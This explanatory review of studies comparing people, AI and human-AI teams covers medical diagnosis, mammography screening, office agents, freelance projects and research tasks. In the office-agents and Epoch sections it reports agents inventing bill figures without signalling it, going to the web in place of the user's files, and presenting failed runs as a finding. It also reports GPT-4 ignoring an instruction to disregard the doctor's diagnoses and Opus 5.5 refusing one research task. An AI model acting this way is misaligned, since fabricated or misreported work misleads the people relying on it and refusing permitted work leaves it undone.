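Suppose a doctor and an AI assess the same 150 patients. Each gives 100 patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 90 of those are ill. Each gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of those are ill. Each alone gets 130 of the 150 patients right, or 87%. They disagree about 20 patients, and in each case the surer one thinks the patient is ill, but none of the 20 is. Following the surer one gets only 120 patients right, or 80%, which is worse than either alone. Averaging the two estimates gives 55% for those 20 patients and leads to the same mistakes.

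The doctor's 90% estimate is correct on average across all the patients she gives it to, but it is badly wrong for those about whom the AI disagrees, and she couldn't tell this from her own record. Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If any fixed rule for turning the two estimates into a yes or no never does worse than the less accurate of the doctor and the AI, it must always follow the same one, except when the other is completely certain, not just 99% sure.

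The exception suggests limiting the reviewer to correcting the AI's obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues also describe two conditions under which more ambitious combinations succeed. One is that the person and the AI make their errors independently, as in the classic result that a majority of independent jurors is more reliable than any one of them. We can't assume this when both look at the same scan. The other is that we have learned from past cases how the two behave together. Someone who had kept a record of the 20 disagreements would call a patient ill only when both estimates were high, and would get 140 patients right, or 93%.

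The theorem is about guarantees, so following whichever of the two is more confident, or averaging them, may still work well on many real tasks. But nobody can know that from confidence figures alone. This is another reason feedback on past cases, which most of the pooled experiments left out, could matter so much.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a person who knows exactly how accurate the AI is can go wrong by misjudging where its information comes from. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake mathematically.

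Suppose a valuer and an AI each estimate the price of a house by averaging facts that are all equally informative. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, so it rises with the number of facts. Before seeing any facts, the valuer has a rough idea of prices in the area, with precision τ₀ (tau). Her facts add τH and the AI's facts add τA. In the model, each estimate's score is its expected loss, here the average squared error, so lower is better.

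Let τ₀ = 1 and let each fact add 0.2. The valuer knows five facts, so τH = 1. The AI has ten, so τA = 2. The valuer already knows four of the AI's ten facts, so the information overlap, λ, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has, is 0.4.

The valuer sees the AI's estimate but not the facts behind it. She treats it as an independent second opinion and combines it with her own estimate, weighting each by its precision. This is correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Her final estimate counts the four shared facts twice and the other seven once. If the shared facts make the house look too valuable, counting them twice pushes her estimate further above the true value. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes how a radiologist may take the AI's agreement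 as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis.

With T = τ₀ + τH + τA, the expected losses are:

- person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τH)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τA)
- person with AI: 1/T + 2λτA/T²

The first term for the person with AI is the loss she would have if the two estimates were independent. The second is the loss added by the overlap, which is zero when there is no overlap. It arises because the variance of a sum includes twice the product of the two weights and the covariance of the two errors. The weights are τH/T and τA/T, and the covariance is λ/τH, so this term is 2λτA/T².

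The table gives the losses as the AI improves and the overlap stays at 0.4. In the last column, the valuer weights the two estimates correctly, allowing for what they share:

| AI's precision τA | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Ideal use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.464 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.422 | 0.412 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.327 |
| 2.5 | 0.500 | 0.286 | 0.321 | 0.286 |

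When the AI is only as good as the valuer (τA = 1), the two together clearly beat either alone, despite the double counting. Once τA passes about 1.71, the AI alone is best. At τA = 2 the valuer still does far better with the AI than without it, so a study without an AI-only arm would report a success. But her loss with the AI is 0.350, compared with 0.333 for the AI alone and 0.327 for ideal use of both estimates. If she could see the AI's separate facts as well as its estimate, she could count each of the 11 facts once and reduce the loss to 0.313.

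More overlap makes the team do worse. If the overlap exceeds one half, a person does worse with a weak AI than she does alone. At λ = 0.6 and τA = 0.2, for example, her loss rises from 0.500 to 0.504. If the overlap exceeds 0.75, the team is never the best option for a person with these precisions, at any level of AI ability. The person alone is best until the AI overtakes her, and after that the AI alone is best.

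Psychologists and economists have found correlation neglect in several experiments that didn't involve AI. Amin and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists in which AI predictions sometimes made diagnoses worse. But their own paper is purely theoretical and doesn't measure how much people double count when they work with AI.

### How much weight people give the AI

The valuer in the model neglects the overlap but otherwise trusts the AI exactly as much as its precision warrants, which real people may not do. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, adds trust to the model. In it, a person chooses between two answers and multiplies the AI's evidence by some factor, where 1 is full trust.

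Less than full trust can be useful because it limits double counting. Take a person who is right 76.0% of the time and an AI that is right 65% of the time, with an overlap of 0.8. Under Kong and colleagues' formula, a person who ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully is right 75.5% of the time. If she gives the AI half that weight, she is right 76.1% of the time. The difference is small, but training people to trust an AI in proportion to its accuracy can make them less accurate if they don't also learn what it shares with them.

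Kong and colleagues then estimated trust from the answers of 643 people in ChatBench, apparently the same experiment with GPT-4o and the weaker Llama that Riedl and Weidmann analysed. The AI's help raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. According to their model, the AI alone does best in the GPT-4o case. Giving the AI's information the right weight would have raised people's accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and hardly at all with Llama.

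These results are much stronger evidence of under-reliance than of correlation neglect. The overlap between people and AI was so small in this dataset that Kong and colleagues could hardly tell whether people allowed for it. The double-counting part of the theory, correlation neglect, therefore still lacks a good test with a modern chatbot.

The GPT-4o result also conflicts with Riedl and Weidmann's finding of complementarity. The two analyses model the answers differently, and Riedl and Weidmann adjust for question difficulty. Whether those people appear to have added anything to GPT-4o evidently depends on the statistical method, so neither result is strong evidence by itself.

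### Mistakes in common

Shared evidence tends to produce shared mistakes, which are easier to measure. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who knows how good her own forecasts are but not how good the AI's are on the task at hand. This is common, since models change often and people keep finding new uses for them.

Whether she can safely use the AI's forecast depends on how its errors relate to hers. If the AI tends to guess too low when she guesses too high, their errors are negatively correlated, and giving its forecast a little weight is sure to reduce her squared error, as long as she can count on the forecast having at least some minimum relation to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, this guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, and her own forecasts noisy enough, to make up for the correlation. She is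 then using the AI because she is weak at the task, which Byun and Wilder describe as a step towards automation.

For models of the GPT-5 family, the errors of people and AI had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors always moved together. On 43 survey experiments in social science, where the task was to predict the size of an effect, the correlation was 0.216. Combining the forecasts with the guaranteed method brought no visible gain on ForecastBench and cut the squared error by about 3% on the survey experiments.

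The ForecastBench figure of 0.963 probably exaggerates the problem. When an event could go either way, two good forecasters will both say something near 50% and so be wrong in the same direction, even if they used different evidence. The squared errors are also strangely high. People scored 0.514 and the AI 0.451, but answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Either the sample or the scale must be unusual, so the figure is a poor guide to forecasting in general.

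Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors more useful by changing its instructions, for example by asking it to correct people's likely errors or to argue against the usual view. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and task turned a positive correlation negative. Contrarian instructions lowered the correlation to −0.338 in the survey experiments and to 0.498 on ForecastBench. Simply asking an AI to think differently from people is evidently not a reliable way to get independent advice.

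### Does the AI alone always win in the end?

Amin and colleagues conclude from their model that automation eventually becomes unavoidable. The argument has three premises:

1. The AI's precision keeps rising.
2. The information overlap stays the same.
3. People don't learn to discount the evidence they share with the AI.

If all three hold and there is any overlap, the AI's precision must eventually pass the threshold above which it does better alone than advising a person. For the valuer, that threshold was 1.71. This conclusion applies only when an AI advises and a person decides, as in the model. It doesn't rule out letting people handle some cases alone.

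The first premise fails if the AI runs out of things to observe. Amin and colleagues divide the available facts into those an AI can reach, such as records and test results, and those it can't, such as some of what a doctor notices at the bedside. However capable the AI becomes, it can't use facts that nobody gives it. If the AI in the house example could reach only eight facts, its precision would stop at 1.6, and the valuer with the AI would always beat the AI alone, with a loss of 0.377 against 0.385. But a new camera or sensor would raise this limit, and so would a valuer who typed in what she had seen. She would then be supplying facts, and the AI might do better if she left the final estimate to it.

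The second premise depends on how AI improves. If a better model draws more facts at random from the same pool, the person will already know about the same share of them. Developers could instead train a model to supply what people lack, as Amin and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both recommend. In ChatBench, the stronger model, GPT-4o, overlapped less with people than Llama did.

The overlap also can't stay at 0.4 forever in the house example, because the valuer knows only five facts. The AI has all of them by the time τA reaches 2.5, and the overlap then has to fall as the AI learns more. Less overlap keeps a person useful only if she still knows something the AI doesn't, and the valuer no longer does.

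The advantage of adding a person can disappear quickly as models improve. In a 2022 experiment, people working with a language model beat both the model alone and people alone on hard questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people did worse after longer conversations with the model. Their explanation is that the successful participants answered what they happened to know and otherwise copied the model. This works well when the model has large gaps in its knowledge, but less well with each new model.

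Amin and colleagues most want the third premise to fail. They suggest training people, or designing screens that separate what the AI adds from what the person already knows. The October 2026 reanalysis of the pooled experiments, led by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives some reason to hope that people can learn when they get feedback. In the model, a person who discounts shared evidence perfectly never does worse than the AI, whatever the AI's precision, but may not do much better. At τA = 2, perfect discounting lowers the loss by about 2%, from the AI's 0.333 to 0.327, and at τA = 2.5 it gives no improvement.

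## Medical diagnosis: doctors, AI, and both

Medicine has more studies comparing trained experts alone, AI alone, and the two together than any other field. These studies show how much expertise helps people avoid rejecting good advice or counting the same evidence twice.

### Chest X-rays

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether AI should replace radiologists or assist them. They paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For some patients, the radiologists saw only the X-ray. For others, they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history gave vital signs, laboratory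 results and the reason for the X-ray. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but was never given a history.

Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to judge each case and treated the average of their estimates as the right answer. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with the specialists, and the AI's score fell if it detected something they missed.

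Agarwal and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of the paper that the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists by this standard. Yet seeing the AI's estimates didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, and slowed them down by about 4%. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

Seeing the AI's estimates did influence the radiologists, shrinking the average gap between their answers and the AI's by 18%. They became more accurate when the AI rated a disease as very unlikely and less accurate when its estimate was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

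Someone who combines evidence correctly can't do worse on average after getting more of it, so Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of the radiologists' mistakes. In the model, someone who makes no mistakes gives a weight of 1 to both her own evidence and what the AI adds. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26. They also double-counted information that both they and the AI had drawn from the X-ray, an error called correlation neglect, which Amin and colleagues later modelled. Underweighting the AI's evidence would only have wasted some of its help, so double counting is needed to explain why the radiologists sometimes did worse with it.

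These mistakes affect who should read which X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide cases between radiologists and AI for one finding, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs). They assumed a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI nothing. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it costs vastly more, radiologists should handle about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. Having a radiologist use the AI's estimate is rarely the best choice. The calculation treats one disease at a time and assumes radiologists would read just as well if they knew the easy cases had gone to the AI.

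### GPT-4 and six written cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored higher alone than doctors who could use it. In late 2023, they gave 50 American doctors, nearly half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases describing real patients, with their history, examination and test results. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

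A correct final diagnosis earned only two points, so these scores are not the share of patients whom the doctors diagnosed correctly. Most of the other points were for listing three plausible diagnoses and the findings for and against each one. A language model can write such lists quickly and in full, while the doctors had limited time. The scores therefore probably exaggerate how much better GPT-4 was at identifying the disease.

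The 92% also comes from only 18 answers, three for each of the six cases. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over doctors working without it runs from 2 to 30 percentage points. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, but the doctors got no training, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model once or never. Goh and colleagues suggested teaching doctors to write better instructions or building tested instructions into the software.

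### Attempts to close the gap

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 with the instructions built in. It analysed each case, compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, and commented on the disagreements. Seventy doctors used it on the same six cases in the winter of 2024–25. Some read GPT-4's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

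Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on ten difficult kidney cases. The trial included 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group gave their answers, saw GPT-5's suggestions, and could then change their answers. An answer counted as right if its top three diagnoses included the correct one.

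| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 goes first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor goes first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Goh and colleagues report medians, while Everett and colleagues report averages. GPT-4's median in the later trial was 90%, about the same as in the earlier one.

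Doctors using the redesigned system didn't beat GPT-4 alone, but they scored close enough that the difference could be chance. Everett and colleagues credit the redesign for the improvement, because the AI alone did no better than before. That is plausible, but none of their doctors used the plain chatbot for comparison. These doctors were also more familiar with the technology. Thirty-nine percent used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. The 75% for doctors without AI is the doctor-first group's score on its initial answers, so part of that group's gain may come from looking at each case twice.

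The order of opinions made no significant difference to the total score, but doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16). This may seem surprising, because people who see an answer first tend to stay close to it. GPT-4 had the same tendency, so its second opinion may largely repeat the doctor's own if she gives hers first. Despite instructions to disregard the doctor's three diagnoses, GPT-4 included all three in its own list in 48% of the cases the researchers checked when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't.

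Skill at questioning a chatbot can't explain the gap in the kidney trial, because every doctor in the AI group saw ready-made suggestions. These doctors still finished 20 points behind GPT-5. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so the risk from a bad suggestion is probably greater than one in 69. Even so, these doctors lost far more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, as did the clinicians in the four failed studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

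The 20 points that GPT-5 added to the doctors' scores may also overstate how much it would help in practice. Most doctors can consult reference works, but the doctors without AI had none.

Training may help, but the evidence is thin. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors took a course in using AI. Those with AI scored 71.4%, and those without scored 42.6%. This is a much bigger gain than Goh and colleagues found with untrained doctors, but the trial compared doctors with and without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the course.

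The form of the advice matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a radiology experiment, a language model's standard answer raised doctors' accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

### Pooling separate answers

A doctor who reads the AI's answer has to decide whether to believe it. Alternatively, the doctor and the AI can answer separately, and a fixed rule can combine the answers.

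Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tried this with 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had entered on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals solve written cases. They gave the same 2,133 cases to five language models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each doctor or model listed one or more diagnoses, most likely first. A program matched different names for the same disease, then gave one point to the first diagnosis on each list, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. It weighted the points by how accurate each model, or doctors in general, had been on a separate set of cases.

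Suppose a doctor and two models have equal weight. Each puts a different disease first, but all three put Lyme disease second. The first choices get one point each, while Lyme disease gets half a point from each list, for a total of one and a half. The group's answer is therefore Lyme disease, which none of them put first.

Combining one doctor with one model gave better results than either alone, and larger mixed groups did better still, even though four of the five models beat the average doctor and all five models together beat 85% of doctors. The doctors could still help because they made different mistakes from the models. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and a single doctor had named it in 30% to 38% of those. When the doctor and the model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer, so points for wrong answers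 were spread over many diseases while points for the right one added up.

The researchers formed the groups afterwards from separate answers, so no doctor in this study worked with an AI. The platform's editors may favour instructive cases over very common or very rare ones. Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. Adding a doctor helped the best model least, so the gain may be smaller with 2026 models.

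Pooling differs from advice because the doctor and the AI reach their diagnoses separately. If a doctor agrees with the AI after seeing its diagnosis, we can't tell whether she would have reached it herself, so her agreement is weaker evidence that it's correct. If she disagrees, she may just be sticking to her first answer.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who also judges without the AI's advice, breaks the tie. The researchers applied the rule to existing answers from ten datasets, four of them on skin cancer or colonoscopy images. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points when they pooled the data.

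The difference comes from the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. Their percentages work out as follows for 1,000 cases, with the AI-only column added for comparison:

| First person and AI disagree | Cases | Right after AI advice | Right after a tie-break | Right with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 210 | 71 | 149 | 210 |
| AI wrong, person right | 130 | 104 | 61 | 0 |
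| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 | 210 |

People who saw the AI's advice usually kept their own answer. This helped them in the 130 cases where the AI was wrong and hurt them in the 210 where it was right. The tie-breaker had no earlier answer to defend and accepted more of the AI's right answers, but also more of its wrong ones.

On these averages, the tie-break rule beats advice but only equals the AI alone. Results varied between datasets, so the rule may still be the best option for some tasks. It costs more because 22% to 49% of cases need a second person, which makes it most attractive where a person has to approve every diagnosis anyway. It also requires people who can do the task themselves. In one dataset, unaided people did barely better than chance on hotel reviews, and the rule did worse than advice on those reviews in three of the comparisons in which the AI explained its answers.

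Voting also helps less when the voters make the same mistakes. If three people are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). In a cancer-diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time, so independent errors would make a majority right 75.6% of the time. The actual majorities were right 70.5% of the time, only about a third of that gain. Participants who had AI help during the task made more varied mistakes, and voting helped them more, though AI could also reduce the benefit of voting by leading everyone to the same mistake.

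### From written cases to patients

All the language-model trials above used written cases, in which someone had already gathered the relevant facts. With a real patient, the doctor has to decide what to ask, examine and test. Test conditions can make AI look much better than it would in a clinic. Margondai and colleagues describe a Microsoft system that diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published cases, on which 21 doctors averaged 20%. The cases were exceptionally difficult, and the doctors were generalists who were not allowed to search for information or ask colleagues.

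Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine. The models beat people in only 33% of comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic or the doctors more experienced. Only 19 of the studies were randomised trials with real-world data.

The evidence from patients is better for AI that reads images. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results by early 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. It assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's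 *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one:

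| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, from two readings per scan to roughly 1.1.

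Gommers and colleagues showed, as they had set out to, that screening with AI would not lead to over 20% more interval cancers. AusDoc reported in its headline that AI cut interval cancers by 12%, but the trial didn't establish this, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Screening is meant to find dangerous cancers that early, but some of these might never have done any harm. With AI, screening also found a larger share of the invasive cancers, which have begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and this is somewhat reassuring.

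In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every scan, including those with the lowest risk scores. AI was used to choose which scans a second radiologist would also read, and to advise the radiologists as they read. The trial shows that AI can replace most second readings without causing more cancers to be missed. It can't show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. It also doesn't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the AI's marks on the scans.

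### The errors doctors still catch

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had an advantage when the AI was unsure. Even without seeing the AI's estimates, they gave higher probabilities of disease to patients who had it than to patients with the same estimate who didn't, so they were evidently using information that the AI did not. An ideal combination of their judgment and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. Part of this advantage may be temporary. The AI lacked clinical histories because privacy rules and practical problems made them hard to collect for training, and a system that could read them would partly catch up.

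The kidney trial suggests that GPT-5 also made some errors that doctors could catch. The doctors kept a wrong answer 93 times when GPT-5's suggestion was right, about a third of the group's answers, yet their accuracy was only 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5's. On these figures, they must have been right in roughly 40 answers where GPT-5 was wrong, well over half of its mistakes. This assumes that GPT-5's score of 77.1% describes the same suggestions that the doctors saw. The trial had only ten cases, so the result may also come from one or two that GPT-5 got wrong and most of the doctors got right.

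Doctors can also check the AI's statements against the patient's record. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 described a patient as having a fever, and a doctor pointed out that the temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. Doctors who have the record and time to read it can make such checks even if their own diagnosis is no better than the AI's.

Doctors are probably less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when the disease is rare. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses most for diseases with an incidence below one in 100,000, where doctors did worst alone. Some doctors also abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

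Doctors who correct an AI seem to do so mostly because they know the answer themselves, and much less because they recognise bad advice. In the data that Berger, Analytis and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right, so they caught errors mainly because they rarely changed their minds. This protects patients only as long as doctors can still make the diagnosis without help. A contested study of colonoscopy, which Margondai and colleagues discuss, raises the possibility that routine use of AI weakens this skill.

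## Longer work: office tasks, software, research and creative writing

A market report or a piece of software takes hours and many steps, and two good versions may have little in common, whereas a diagnosis is a single answer that specialists can often agree afterwards was right or wrong. Most studies of longer work use one of two designs. Some compare people working alone with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a task over many steps by themselves. Others compare people who have AI with people who don't. Neither design is a three-arm comparison, because the first leaves out people and AI working together and the second leaves out AI working alone.

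### Sixteen office tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities, gave people and AI agents the same 16 computer tasks, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. The researchers hired three freelancers for each task and ran four agents on it: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. A program then checked each result at several points. The study compared people working alone with AI working alone, but had no full arm in which the two worked together.

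The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's, but on the tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. They were also much cheaper. The freelancers charged $24.79 a task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude.

At those prices, a firm could run the Claude version ten times for the cost of one freelancer and keep the best result. But the firm would have to recognise the best result, and some of the agents' failures looked like successes. One agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it invented plausible numbers and gave no sign that it had. Another couldn't extract the numbers from company reports the user had supplied, and looked for reports on the web instead. That may do no harm when the reports are public, but it would be useless or worse with a company's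 private files.

The freelancers also did useful things that nobody had asked for. Two-thirds of those who designed the web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, which none of the agents did.

Freelancers in the person-only arm could choose their own tools, and they used AI in about a quarter of their work. Compared with those who didn't use it, freelancers who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster, while those who had it do the whole task and then reviewed and repaired the result worked 17.7% slower. The 17.7% figure comes from only about three of the 48 human attempts, so it is weak evidence against having people check an AI's work. Wang and colleagues also suspect that these slower freelancers knew less about the task to begin with.

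Wang and colleagues tried dividing the steps of a task between a person and an agent. The agent, Manus, had failed at a data analysis because it couldn't find the right files in the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus produced a correct spreadsheet and did the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This shows that such a division can work, but the researchers picked a task where they could identify the step the agent had failed at and do it themselves. A firm could also put the files where the agent can reach them, and then it wouldn't need the person next time.

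Wang and colleagues fixed the invented bill figures in a different way. They gave the agent a record of how a person had done the job, opening the bills one by one and copying out the figures, and the agent then filled in the spreadsheet correctly. The person contributed a method, which a firm has to pay for only once.

These agents are now old. They did almost everything by writing programs, even design work, and were poor at anything that required looking at a screen. OpenAI reports that its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, taking roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations.

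### Freelance projects and a research group's own work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can replace a professional on a whole commission, such as an animated advertisement or a new design for an engagement ring. It uses 240 real freelance projects, which the technology site The Decoder values at $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article. Human judges decide whether the agent's version is at least as good as the professional's.

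When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, managed it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best result is probably higher by now.

At that success rate, AI isn't necessarily cheap either. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt cost that much, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average project was worth. A client who could tell in advance which projects suit the AI would pay much less for each acceptable result.

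The index compares AI alone with a person alone. It didn't test professionals using the AI, so it can't show how much work a person would have to add to the 84% that failed.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested whether models could do its staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. Epoch could hand a task over to a model only if the model scored 100% on it.

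When a model scores 65%, a person may have to do more than the remaining third of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. A person would be left with a false finding unless they noticed the mistake and ran the experiment again.

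Newer models did better in November, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a firm choosing between them on those scores would have missed the gap.

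Epoch tested AI working alone, but compared it with a standard for human work rather than with measured human results. If Epoch graded its employees' everyday work against the same list, they might not score 100% either.

### Who should direct the experiments

On some research tasks, AI working alone now does better than experts with AI help. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well people and models choose experiments. It uses eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, each of which ends in a numerical score. A "Researcher", either a person or a model, decides which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the last one. A separate agent, the "Coder", writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The Coder was Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, and it had no information about whether the Researcher was a person or a model.

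The experts' arm is therefore a collaboration in which a person directs and an AI programs. The other arm is AI-only, with one AI directing another. TasteVal doesn't test people who do their own programming. It also doesn't test experts who choose experiments with an AI's advice, because the rules forbade the experts to use AI for that.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend four to 16 hours reading about the subject first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models to beat. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI computing, for up to 40 hours, and had to finish within 120 hours.

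Efficiency here compares the computing time needed to reach the same score, so a model that needs 20 hours on the chip where the expert needed 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay at $119 an hour.

The interval is wide because the results differed from task to task, often by a factor of ten or more, so an expert may well be the better choice for some of them. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn left out of its average. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the scores for their final results, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months.

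These results give no sign that the experts had more original ideas than the AI systems. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by how far they departed from published methods. None contained a major component new to the literature, nor did any of the experts' submissions.

The experts were better at one thing, telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A person could add this caution to a model's work, though writing it into the model's instructions may be cheaper.

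In another comparison of AI alone with experts, agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. Opus 5.5 beat the expert's solution in hidden tests on 86 of the 100 tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026).

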